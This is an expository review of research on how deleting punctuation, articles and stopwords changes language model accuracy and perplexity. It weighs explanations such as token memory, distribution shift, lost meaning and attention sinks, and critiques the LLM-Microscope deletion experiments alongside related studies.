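# Removing or Changing Punctuation and Stopwords: Effects on Language Model Performance

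## What is removed, what is measured and what could explain a loss

A language model estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and it writes by picking likely pieces one after another. To learn what a model relies on, researchers often damage its input and see how its performance changes. One of the simplest ways to do this is to delete the punctuation, or very common small words such as "the", "of" and "and". People can still read such text fairly well, and headlines and telegrams drop the same words. Language models usually do somewhat worse on the altered text than on the original.

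Researchers disagree about why removing punctuation and stopwords hurts performance. One explanation is that models store information about the preceding text at commas, full stops and articles, so deleting these also deletes that information. If so, tools that shorten prompts by cutting small words remove some of the model's stored context. Another explanation is that models learned from ordinary prose and do worse on stripped text because it differs from that prose. In that case, some training on stripped text should fix the problem.

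### How a transformer reads text

The models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind GPT, Gemini and Claude (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to the vector at every position in two steps. An attention step adds information from other positions, and then a feed-forward step works on each position separately. The vectors that build up at a token, layer by layer, are its token state. The model uses the state at the last token to compute probabilities for the next token.

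Attention does its fetching through many small units, or heads, that work side by side. At position *i* a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the layer below's output vector at position *j*, *W* is a learned matrix that selects what to copy from that vector, and *a<sub>i,j</sub>* is the attention weight, which sets how strongly position *i* draws on position *j*. The head scores how well the two positions match, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Because the sum runs only over *j* ≤ *i*, a token can draw on itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. The weights must add up to one even when no available token holds useful information, so the head still gives weight to some of them.

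In "After the scan, he slept", the state at the comma can hold information about the scan and anything before it, but not about who slept. When the model reaches "he", it can get information about the scan by attending to "scan" directly or to the comma, whose state may already contain a summary. Deleting the comma removes only the second option. A storage explanation therefore requires both that the comma's state hold information about earlier text and that the model depend on reading it there, even though the original words are still available.

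### The tokens that experiments delete

A punctuation token is a token consisting of a mark such as a comma, a full stop or a question mark. A stopword is a very common word on a fixed list that programmers habitually remove from a text before processing it. A function word, such as a preposition, a conjunction or an article ("a", "an" or "the"), has a grammatical role and little meaning of its own. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

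Studies differ on which tokens count as function words or stopwords. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, count the three articles, ten prepositions and six punctuation marks as function tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) classifies tokens by part of speech and treats punctuation separately from function words. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, use frequency alone, taking the most common tokens in a large training corpus until these cover 40 per cent of it. This yields 122 tokens, including the digits, "not", "time" and "people". The class is looser still when a language model does the deleting. *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* (2025) found that models were good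 at identifying stopwords but often deleted words that do not traditionally count as stopwords.

Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, yet many stopword lists contain it, including the English list in NLTK, a widely used programming library.

### One example, stripped in four ways

The table below strips two sentences about a nurse and a patient, using NLTK's list for the stopwords.

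| Version | What remains | Words | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | The nurse did not give the patient a sedative. After the scan, he slept in the chair. | 17 | 3 |
| No articles | nurse did not give patient sedative. After scan, he slept in chair. | 12 | 3 |
| No punctuation | The nurse did not give the patient a sedative After the scan he slept in the chair | 17 | 0 |
| No stopwords | nurse give patient sedative. scan, slept chair. | 7 | 3 |
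| No stopwords or punctuation | nurse give patient sedative scan slept chair | 7 | 0 |

Ten of the seventeen words are stopwords, which is not unusual. Stopwords made up about half of all words in the narratives that *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) analysed. The count also depends on the definition. Stopwords and punctuation together account for 13 of the 20 words and marks, while Dangal and Shakya's definition of a function token covers 9 and Zhang and colleagues' list covers 11.

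Without articles, the text keeps roughly the same meaning. Without punctuation, "After the scan" can attach to the sedative, so that the nurse withheld the drug only at that moment. Removing stopwords also removes the negation, so the nurse appears to give the sedative. Losing prepositions can also obscure the meaning, though less obviously. In a pair of sentences from *Charting trajectories*, Cinderella either looks for a slipper hidden in the castle or looks at a slipper hidden by the castle. Without stopwords, both become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle". *TRIM* (2024), which looks for function words that a model can safely omit to save cost, points out that readers can easily restore a missing "the", "to" or "in" from context, whereas a missing pronoun could be any pronoun. For example, the last row of the table doesn't show that "he" was the one who slept.

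The deletions also change the positions of the remaining words. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the intact text has 20 tokens and the shortest version has 7. "Chair" moves from position 19 to position 7, and the distance from "patient" to "slept" shrinks from nine positions to three. These changes could hurt a model, but they could also help it by bringing facts in the text closer to any question about them.

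A deletion can also change how the tokenizer splits the neighbouring words. Many tokenizers include the space before a word in its token, so "nurse" in the middle of a sentence and "nurse" at the start of a text get different tokens, and one may be a single token while the other is split into several. Zhang and colleagues' list has separate entries for "The" with and without a space before it, and another for a full stop combined with a line break. Deleting that full stop leaves a different token, the bare line break.

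Changing how a text is split into tokens can lower performance even when the text itself stays the same. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split unchanged text into tokens at random. Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, fell by 3.7 points for a Qwen model, 11.6 for a Llama model and 16.3 for an OLMo model. The effect is probably much smaller in a deletion experiment, because a deletion changes the split only at the edges of the gaps, not throughout the text. Any loss from this effect is still unrelated to the information stored at a comma.

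### Perplexity, recall and accuracy

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where *P*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x<sub><t</sub>*) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at place *t*, given everything before it. The expression inside the brackets is the average prediction loss, the same quantity that *Memory Tokens* (2025), a paper on packing a whole text into one added token, minimises in its training. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

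Comparing the perplexity of an intact text with that of a stripped one can be misleading because the two averages cover different tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained, the average loss was 1.64 (a perplexity of about 5) for a function token that followed a content token and 4.27 (about 72) for a content token that followed a function token. Deleting function words removes easy predictions from the average, so perplexity will rise even if the model predicts every remaining word as well as before. A fair comparison scores the same target words in both versions.

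To measure recall, an experimenter plants a fact in the context, adds other text, and checks whether the model can still produce the fact. Dangal and Shakya plant four sentences of identical form with four invented names, and count a success when the model ranks the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed about 25 per cent of the time. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored between 10 and 17 per cent. A model that does no better than guessing has no recall to lose, so an experimenter cannot learn whether tokens stored anything by deleting them from its input.

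Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, must also be compared with chance. MMLU gives four options per question, so a model that guesses gets 25 per cent. A model that falls from 40 to 35 per cent loses a third of its margin over guessing, although its score drops by only an eighth.

### Four explanations of a loss

If a model does worse on stripped text, by any measure, there are at least four possible causes, and they can act together.

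The memory role is the hypothesis that a token's state stores information about earlier text that the model later uses. The main reason to take it seriously for small tokens is that *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found more recoverable context in the states at punctuation and determiners (articles and words like "this") than in the states at nouns.

Distribution shift is a difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it is tested on. *Charting trajectories* keeps stopwords and notes in passing that developers do not typically remove them from training text, so removing them afterwards may make models perform worse. If distribution shift fully explains the loss from removing commas, any other edit that makes a text equally unusual should reduce performance by about as much.

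Performance may drop because some of the deleted words carried meaning that the answer depended on and that neither a person nor a model can recover. This explanation doesn't depend on how transformers work. It is most plausible for stopwords such as "not" and least plausible for articles.

The remaining explanation concerns attention sinks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, define a sink as a token that receives a great deal of attention but contributes very little content. A common explanation for sinks is that attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read puts its surplus attention on an uninformative token, where it does little damage. If the sink is removed, the surplus must go to tokens whose content is irrelevant to the head. Delimiters can be sinks, so removing punctuation could have this effect. But Su and colleagues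 also report that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token of the text receives the most attention in 98 per cent of heads. A text still has a first token after its commas are removed, so losing a few lesser sinks might matter little.

A token's importance to a model does not by itself show which of these roles it plays. *What Layers When* (2025) added gates that learn which computations a model can skip, and found that they assign exceptionally high importance to punctuation and to the marker that opens a text. It suggests that the model may use these tokens either to dilute its attention or as reference points for where one stretch of context ends and another begins. *Do Punctuation Tokens Act as Sinks, Summaries, and Anchors in Transformers?*, a University of Oxford project description for students, lists much the same roles and proposes removing, shuffling and inserting punctuation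 to distinguish between them.

Five designs recur in the literature. Test-time deletion removes punctuation or stopwords from the input of a model trained on intact text. Matched random deletion removes the same number of words at random, for comparison. Insertion adds punctuation marks where there were none. A retraining control trains and tests the model on stripped text. Attention masking leaves the text intact but prevents later tokens from attending to chosen tokens. The possible explanations for a loss predict different results under these designs, though the differences are not always large enough to tell the explanations apart.

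| Design | Memory role | Distribution shift | Lost meaning | Loss of an attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time deletion | Drop, larger when the answer depends on distant text | Drop, larger the odder the text looks | Drop where the answer needed the deleted words | Drop if the deleted tokens were sinks |
| Matched random deletion | Small tokens cost more than their meaning would suggest, perhaps more than random words | Equal cost for equally odd text | Random words cost more, since many are content words | Sinks cost more than random words |
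| Insertion | Gain where a new mark can store a finished clause | Drop if the mark looks out of place, gain if it makes the text more normal | No change unless the mark alters the sense | Little change, since the text already has sinks |
| Retraining control | Drop remains, unless the model learns to store the information elsewhere | Drop disappears | Drop remains | Drop disappears once the model settles on other sinks |
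| Attention masking | Drop, larger at long range | Little change, since the text is normal | Little change, if neighbouring words can still read the token | Drop, since the surplus attention goes elsewhere |

Under all four explanations, deleting punctuation or stopwords at test time should lower accuracy (see the row for test-time deletion). If an experiment makes only this change, only the size of the drop or the questions on which it occurs can therefore favour one explanation over the others.

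The retraining control is more useful, but it tests the lost-meaning explanation better than the memory-role one. If the drop disappears after retraining, the stripped text still contained what the task required, which is evidence against lost meaning. It is not evidence against the memory role, which is a claim about models trained with commas. A model trained without them may learn to store at its nouns whatever an ordinary model stores at its commas.

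Masking a comma from every later token at every layer has the same effect on those tokens as deleting the comma and leaving a gap in the position numbering. A mask this complete therefore removes the comma's meaning and the familiar look of the text, along with anything the comma stored. The table assumes a narrower mask, which lets neighbouring tokens read the comma and blocks only distant ones. Even then, performance could drop because the model lost either stored information or an attention sink. A sink should work regardless of what earlier text its state encodes, so separating the two explanations requires interventions on the content of the states, like those *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) carried out on GPT-2 and other models.

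### Two senses of memory

"Memory" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean retaining information from the current context. For example, a model can read that a nurse withheld a sedative and still use that fact a hundred words later. This information is held in the token states and is lost once the text is removed. "Memory" can also mean knowledge from training, such as the name of Russia's capital, which is stored in the model's weights. Ferrando and colleagues describe a view in which the feed-forward layers work like a key-value store, with a pattern in the incoming vector triggering a learned output. Deleting a comma from a prompt cannot erase knowledge stored in the weights, but it may make the model worse at recalling it.

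This distinction affects how to interpret benchmark results. MMLU mostly tests knowledge from training, since the text of a question seldom contains the answer. BABILong scatters a few facts through thousands of tokens of irrelevant prose, so it tests how well a model retains information from its current context. If deleting stopwords lowers a model's MMLU score, that is rather weak evidence that stopwords store context.

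Zhang and colleagues' function token hypothesis is mainly about knowledge from training. They claim that function tokens activate the learned features (interpretable components of a token state) that best predict what comes next, and that a model acquires features because it has to predict the content tokens that follow function tokens. As evidence, they report that ten very common tokens together activate about 76 per cent of the features in a middle layer of Gemma2-9B. They also report that adding a "Russia" feature at the final line break of a prompt makes the model place Mount Fuji in Russia, and that content tokens after function tokens had the highest prediction loss throughout the training of two models.

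The 76 per cent is less striking than it looks, because a single activation anywhere in about five million tokens counts as a link between a token and a feature. A full stop occurs constantly, so it has far more chances to be linked to features than a rare noun. One case study comes close to addressing current context. In it, a feature for "Russia" is first active at the word itself and becomes active again at later function tokens. But Zhang and colleagues did not delete any function tokens or measure how long a model retains a fact from its prompt. Dangal and Shakya nonetheless extend the hypothesis to the current context, and picture function tokens as a relay chain that carries earlier text forward. The feature counts give little support to this claim about storage.

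## Deleting punctuation and stopwords from benchmark questions

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, who deleted nothing, Razzhigaev and colleagues removed punctuation, stopwords or articles from questions in two benchmarks. The four models they tested nearly always did worse. Their paper, *LLM-Microscope*, also estimates how much earlier text a decoder can recover from the state at a single token. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often store important information about the context in punctuation, stopwords and articles. The drop in accuracy is probably real, but it supports this conclusion less than the paper suggests.

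### Recovering earlier text from one token

To score a token, Razzhigaev and colleagues run a text through the model they are studying and collect the token's vectors from every layer. A small trained network combines these into one vector. A second copy of the model receives that vector and tries to write out all the text that came before the token. They train this copy for the purpose, on collections of simple stories, textbook passages and code. The contextualization score of the token at position *i* is

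$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the combined vector and *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>*i*−1</sub> are the tokens before it. The score is a prediction loss, so a lower value means that the copy recovered more. For the full stop after "sedative" in the example of the nurse, the copy would have to produce "The nurse did not give the patient a sedative" from the full stop's vectors alone.

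Razzhigaev and colleagues scored random fragments of Wikipedia articles in this way. In every model they examined, including several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average loss. Prepositions also had low loss, while nouns and adjectives had the highest. One possible reason is that a noun's state has to represent the noun itself, and recovering the noun does not lower the copy's loss. The word "the" has little meaning of its own, so more of its vector may be free to represent the preceding text.

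The score shows that the information is present in a token's state, but not that the model uses it. The copy is trained at length specifically to read these vectors, and nothing guarantees that later tokens in the original model read the same information through attention. Razzhigaev and colleagues raise a narrower concern, that the results may depend on the added network's design and training data.

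They also report that tokens with more recoverable context tend to change in a simpler way from layer to layer. To measure this, they fit one linear map from each layer's vectors to the next layer's and check how far each token departs from it. The correlation ranges from 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B to 0.05 in Llama-3-8B, though they call it strong in the abstract. In the four models used in the deletion test, it is 0.37, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the highest of these accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation. The correlation describes how a token's vectors change between layers and does not show whether later tokens depend on them.

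### The deletion test

The two benchmarks were MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge from training, and BABILong-4k, which tests memory for the current context. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and the models answered it zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt. BABILong-4k mixes facts from bAbI, a set of simple artificial reasoning tasks, with irrelevant prose from old books, in texts of up to 4,000 tokens. AIRI, the research institute of all seven *LLM-Microscope* authors, describes BABILong as a more complex version of the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find a small piece of information in a long text.

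Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted stopwords, punctuation, both, or only the articles "a", "an" and "the". In a fifth condition, they asked GPT-4o to delete only the stopwords and punctuation marks it could remove without changing the meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its average losses are simple means over the four models.

| Benchmark | Model | Intact | No stopwords | No punctuation | Neither | No articles | GPT-4o's selection |
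|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 34.7 | 39.1 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 37.7 |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| MMLU | Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 36.5 | 41.9 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | *Average loss (points)* | | 5.3 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| BABILong-4k | Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
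| BABILong-4k | Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| BABILong-4k | Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| BABILong-4k | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| BABILong-4k | *Average loss (points)* | | 5.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

Accuracy fell in 39 of the 40 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3-8B on BABILong, which scored 0.1 points higher with articles removed than on the intact text. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same questions and models, but such a consistent drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

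Individual differences are harder to judge, because the paper gives no error bars and doesn't say how many BABILong questions it used. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) scored the same unchanged items twice and found that 7.5 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong, even though the models always output their most likely next token. If switches at that rate were equally likely in either direction, rerunning 1,000 questions would typically change the score by about 0.9 points. Losses of four to eight points are much larger than that, but Mistral's loss of 0.5 points on BABILong without articles is smaller.

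The four models averaged only 40.3 per cent on MMLU with the text intact, about 15 points above chance. Deleting stopwords removed roughly a third of this margin, and deleting punctuation or articles removed about 7 per cent of it. Developers usually publish higher MMLU scores for models like these, often from prompts that begin with several worked examples. The test measures how deletion affects models that were already getting most questions wrong, though the weak baseline doesn't invalidate the comparison.

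The prompt format may also have contributed to the drop in scores. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that one Llama 3.1 model scored between 35 and 75 per cent on the same multiple-choice benchmark, depending on the separator character in the prompt. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't say whether they stripped only the questions or also the answer options and the surrounding formatting. If they also removed the punctuation after the option letters, scores could have fallen partly because the prompt no longer looked like a multiple-choice question.

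On BABILong, the scores may have reached a floor. Without stopwords and punctuation, all four models scored between 30.7 and 32.2 per cent, although their intact scores ranged from 36.6 to 42.0. A model might be able to score about 31 per cent by naming a plausible answer without finding the relevant fact, but this is a conjecture, because the paper doesn't report a score for guessing. Such a floor would explain why Llama-3.2-3B, which started highest, lost the most (9.8 points) and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which started lowest, lost the least (4.4). It would also explain why deleting both stopwords and punctuation lowered BABILong scores by only 7.1 points, when the separate losses (5.8 for stopwords and 3.9 for punctuation) add up to 9.7. On MMLU, where the models stayed well above chance, the separate losses add up to 6.4 points and the joint loss was 6.2.

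### Do the tokens with the most context cost the most?

Deleting articles, the most common determiners, lowered performance by only 1.1 points on MMLU and 1.4 on BABILong. Deleting all stopwords lowered it four to five times as much. This is unexpected if models depend on the information that the contextualization score detects, since deleting determiners and punctuation should then do the most damage.

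Texts contain fewer articles than stopwords, so the total losses don't show how much each deleted word matters. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many tokens they deleted, but *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Chokshi, 2026) provides a rough guide. It shortened 1,242 English prompts to save money. Deleting NLTK's stopwords, except for negations and question words, removed 30 per cent of the tokens. Deleting articles and auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "have" removed 12 per cent. If the benchmark texts are similar, articles alone account for less than two fifths of the tokens that stopword deletion removes. They account for about a fifth of the resulting loss on MMLU and a quarter on BABILong. Per token, deleting articles therefore seems to reduce performance about as much as deleting other stopwords, or somewhat less, although the contextualization score would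 lead one to expect a larger loss.

The storage explanation could still hold if a model keeps the same information at several tokens, so that deleting the articles does little harm while the punctuation and prepositions remain. This may well be true, but it makes the explanation much harder to test by deletion, because it would fit either a small or a large loss in performance.

If the storage explanation is right, deleting punctuation or stopwords should lower scores more when the answer depends on distant text. The results fit this prediction better for punctuation than for stopwords. Deleting punctuation lowered scores by 1.1 points on MMLU, where the questions are short, and by 3.9 points on BABILong, where the answer may depend on a sentence thousands of tokens back. Deleting stopwords lowered scores by nearly the same amount on both benchmarks (5.3 and 5.8 points).

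The difference has at least two other possible explanations. A BABILong text loses far more marks than an MMLU question because it is longer, and several pages of prose without a full stop are more unusual than one question without a comma. Full stops also separate the planted facts from the book around them. If "Anna went to the kitchen." stands between a sentence about the weather and one about a coachman, deleting the marks runs the fact into its neighbours, and a model has to infer where it begins and ends. Razzhigaev and colleagues could have narrowed down the explanations by varying the distance between the fact and the question. If the marks between them stored the fact, they would matter more at longer distances.

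Razzhigaev and colleagues write in their abstract that removing stopwords, articles or commas is particularly harmful, but none of their five conditions removes commas alone. The "no punctuation" condition removes all punctuation, so the results don't show whether most of the loss comes from commas or from other marks, such as full stops.

According to its description of the experiment, *LLM-Microscope* also didn't use the contextualization scores to choose which tokens to delete, although its conclusion refers to removing "high-context tokens". A more direct test would delete commas with low reconstruction loss from one copy of a text and an equal number of commas with high loss from another. Both copies would lose the same kind of mark and look equally odd, so a difference in accuracy would be evidence that the recoverable context matters. *LLM-Microscope* has the scores needed for this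 comparison but doesn't make it. It also doesn't compare its deletions with random deletion or test models trained on stripped text.

### Deletion changes what the question asks

One objection to the experiment is that some deletions remove meaning needed to answer the question. With NLTK's stopword list, "Which of these is not a mammal?" and "Which of these is a mammal?" both become "mammal?", although they have different answers.

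Deleting stopwords can also damage questions about places and times. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta et al., 2018) avoided standard stopword lists such as NLTK's because they include words like "after", which can matter in questions such as "who ranked right after turkey?" BABILong's questions are about simple facts, and much of a fact's meaning can depend on small words. In an invented example, "Anna went to the kitchen after the office" becomes "Anna went kitchen office", which no longer shows whether Anna is now in the kitchen or the office.

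Razzhigaev and colleagues don't name their stopword list. They describe it as common English function words and give "the", "an" and "and" as examples. The stopword condition would measure something considerably different if the list also contained "not" and "after". Chokshi kept all negations and question words, reasoning that deleting "not" or "why" would change the meaning catastrophically.

Chokshi's results suggest that keeping those words isn't always enough. GPT-4o-mini answered each prompt in its original and shortened forms, and Chokshi measured how similar the two answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.97 when the prompt barely changed. After stopwords, filler words and a few long-winded phrases were removed, it was 0.86 for MMLU questions and 0.67 for HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene.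 Chokshi attributes the low HellaSwag figure to the loss of small words that specify exactly what is happening in the scene, and these words plausibly carry information that the content words don't. However, the scores don't measure accuracy, since a changed answer may be a better one, and each benchmark contributed only 100 prompts.

The results in Razzhigaev and colleagues' table also fit the objection fairly well. Articles contribute least to meaning, and deleting them lowered scores least on average. If the losses roughly add, about four fifths of the stopword loss on MMLU came from prepositions, pronouns, auxiliary verbs and other words that can determine what a question means. The objection less easily explains why deleting articles lowered scores at all. "Which gas is most abundant in atmosphere?" means the same as the full question, yet all four models did slightly worse on MMLU without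 articles.

### Letting GPT-4o choose the deletions

Razzhigaev and colleagues address this objection with the fifth condition, in which GPT-4o was meant to delete only what a reader can spare. The models still did worse, by 2.4 points on MMLU and 4.5 on BABILong. If GPT-4o deleted only what a reader can spare, lost meaning can't be the whole explanation. The abstract accordingly says that performance drops "even if removing only irrelevant tokens".

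How far this answers the objection depends on whether GPT-4o preserved the meaning, and its instructions leave some room for doubt. GPT-4o was told to delete stopwords and punctuation only where this doesn't alter the meaning. But if deleting all of them would alter it, GPT-4o was to delete those that "contribute the least to the meaning". This is a weaker requirement, because deleting even those could alter the meaning. The instructions also list "in", "on" and "at" among the typical words that add little meaning, although these words express location. Finally, the instructions don't mention any question or task, so GPT-4o may delete a preposition that seems expendable in the passage but is needed to answer a question about location.

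Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report any check, manual or automated, of GPT-4o's edits. *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* gives some idea of how well models follow such instructions. It tested five open models on removing stopwords from English tweets and news articles, and compared the results with NLTK's list. The models removed between 44 and 84 per cent of the words on the list and between 13 and 30 per cent of the words that weren't on it. If half the words in a text were stopwords, Gemma-2, the most accurate of the five, would delete about 42 stopwords and 7 other words from every hundred. Llama-3.1 would delete about 41 stopwords and 15 other words, so more than a quarter of its deletions would be words outside the list.

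Not all of these extra deletions were mistakes. The models were instructed to judge by context, and they often deleted "user", which carries little information in a collection of tweets. The five models are also much smaller than GPT-4o, which would probably follow the instructions better. But a BABILong text is far longer than a tweet, and a model that has to copy thousands of tokens with small omissions has many chances to drop something important.

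On MMLU, deleting only what GPT-4o selected lowered the score by 2.4 points, while deleting every stopword and punctuation mark lowered it by 6.2. The smaller loss could support the objection, if it came from sparing the meaningful words, or it could just reflect fewer deletions. If GPT-4o deleted about two fifths as many tokens as the blanket rule did, the loss per deleted token was about the same, and its choice of tokens made no difference. The paper doesn't report the number of deletions, which would help to separate these explanations.

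The BABILong results are odder because neither Mistral nor Qwen did better on GPT-4o's version than on the version without any stopwords or punctuation. Mistral scored 31.2 per cent on GPT-4o's version and 31.4 on the fully stripped one, and Qwen scored 30.8 and 32.2. If GPT-4o deleted only stopwords and punctuation, its version still contained everything in the fully stripped text and probably a good deal more.

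Chance could explain the 0.2-point difference in Mistral and perhaps the 1.4-point difference in Qwen. If guessing would score about 31 per cent, both models were performing at chance in both conditions, and the order of the scores means nothing. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have deleted parts of the facts themselves. If all four models read the same shortened texts, the Llama models should then have lost about as much as the others, but they lost only about three points on GPT-4o's version, while Mistral and Qwen lost about six. Missing facts could therefore explain at most half of the loss in Mistral and Qwen. The rest would have to come from something that affects some models more than others. It could be an effect of distribution shift, because an unevenly stripped text, with articles in one sentence and none in the next, may be harder for some models to read than an evenly stripped one.

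So the reply only partly succeeds. Something besides lost meaning probably lowers accuracy, because GPT-4o is unlikely to have changed the meaning of MMLU questions often enough to cause the whole loss of 2.4 points. But the condition was designed to rule out lost meaning, and it does not test for distribution shift, because text with its expendable words removed is still unlike the text these models learned from.

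### An older model that relied on a shortcut

Years before *LLM-Microscope*, Mudrakarta and colleagues showed another way a model can depend on small words. They studied Neural Programmer, a non-transformer network that answers questions about a table by choosing a short sequence of operations, such as taking the first row or the largest value, and running them on the table. The network correctly answered 33.5 per cent of the test questions, which came from WikiTableQuestions, a collection of about 22,000 questions about Wikipedia tables.

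Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out which words drove the network's choices. This technique moves the input step by step from an empty question to the real one and adds up how much each word changes the probability of the network's output along the way. Small words influenced the choice of operation more than nouns and adjectives did. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered an operation called "next". Without "at", the network chose a different operation and gave the wrong answer.

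Mudrakarta and colleagues then deleted a list of small words from the questions that the network had answered correctly, and accuracy fell to 28.5 per cent, a loss of roughly one correct answer in seven. This design exaggerates the damage somewhat, because they didn't retest the questions that the network had got wrong. Any wrong answers that the deletion would have corrected were therefore not counted.

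The published list of deleted words doesn't include "at", so the example about ethnicity illustrates the mechanism but wasn't part of the test. Some words on the list had similar effects. "The" was among the triggers for taking the last row and for taking the smallest value, and "of" was among those for counting. These associations have little to do with what the words mean. The network presumably learned them because certain phrasings happened to appear with certain operations in its training questions.

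Adding words lowered accuracy even more than deleting them. When Mudrakarta and colleagues put "in not a lot of words" in front of each question, accuracy fell from 33.5 to 20.6 per cent, and to 10.0 when the phrase came at the end. More neutral additions, such as "please answer", lowered accuracy by only a few points. The network failed with the harmful phrases because they contained words that triggered irrelevant operations. The questions kept all their original words, so whatever the network might have stored at them was still available.

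This is a learned shortcut, and it can make small words important even if they play no part in memory. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that training on questions without stopwords might fix it, which makes it similar to distribution shift. There is no evidence that the models in *LLM-Microscope* rely on such shortcuts, and large language models learn from far more varied text than Neural Programmer did. But a language model could also use "which of the following" or a final question mark to identify an exam question. Deleting such cues might lower accuracy even if the model retains the content of the question.

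### Tests on newer models

No study appears to have repeated the deletion test from Razzhigaev and colleagues' *LLM-Microscope* on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is by Hu and colleagues, who studied how typing errors and dictation affect language models. Two of their changes to the text resemble deletions in that test. One drops every second article or preposition, and the other removes all punctuation and capitalization, as basic speech-recognition software might.

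Hu and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The newest was Qwen3-8B, from 2025. Each model answered five different samples of up to 200 questions from each benchmark. They altered only the wording of the question and left the answer options and formatting alone, so that the prompt still looked like a multiple-choice question or a programming task. The table gives the average change in accuracy, with the standard deviation over the 25 combinations of model and sample.

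| Benchmark | Task | Half the articles and prepositions removed | Punctuation and capitals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (science and technology) | Ten-way multiple choice | +0.1 ± 2.0 | −0.1 ± 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | +0.3 ± 2.2 | −0.8 ± 2.9 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | −0.7 ± 1.8 | −2.2 ± 3.1 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | −0.5 ± 4.0 | −4.5 ± 3.9 |

Removing half the articles and prepositions made practically no difference. The standard deviations, which are large compared with the averages, describe how much individual combinations vary. If the 25 combinations are independent, the uncertainty in the average is about a fifth of the standard deviation, or 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro, so a loss of two points or more would have been visible.

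However, this treatment was mild, keeping about 94 per cent of the original tokens, whereas removing all stopwords deletes about 30 per cent. Across all 18 alterations for which they measured token survival, Hu and colleagues found that models lost more accuracy when fewer of the question's original tokens survived, with a correlation of 0.79. This suggests that their treatment should reduce accuracy much less than deleting all stopwords did in *LLM-Microscope*. The result of this treatment is evidence against the idea that models need every article and preposition, but it doesn't show that newer models can do without stopwords altogether.

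The punctuation result is more comparable because all punctuation was removed. On MMLU-Pro, it agrees reasonably well with the older models' small loss of 1.1 points on MMLU. The losses are larger on arithmetic and code, where the model has to write out a solution rather than pick one. The text was also lowercased, which can turn a word into a different token or split it into different pieces, so removing punctuation may account for only part of these losses.

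To see how models go wrong when sentence boundaries become unclear, Hu and colleagues also examined 20 arithmetic problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in their original written form but failed when another model had rephrased them as casual speech. In 11 of these, the model attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks. When the rephrasing put this fact in a long chain of clauses, the model treated it as a joint limit for two DVDs. None of the 20 failures was a calculation error. Removing punctuation and capitals from the original wording did little harm, so Hu and colleagues attributed the failures to the run-on grammar rather than the missing punctuation.

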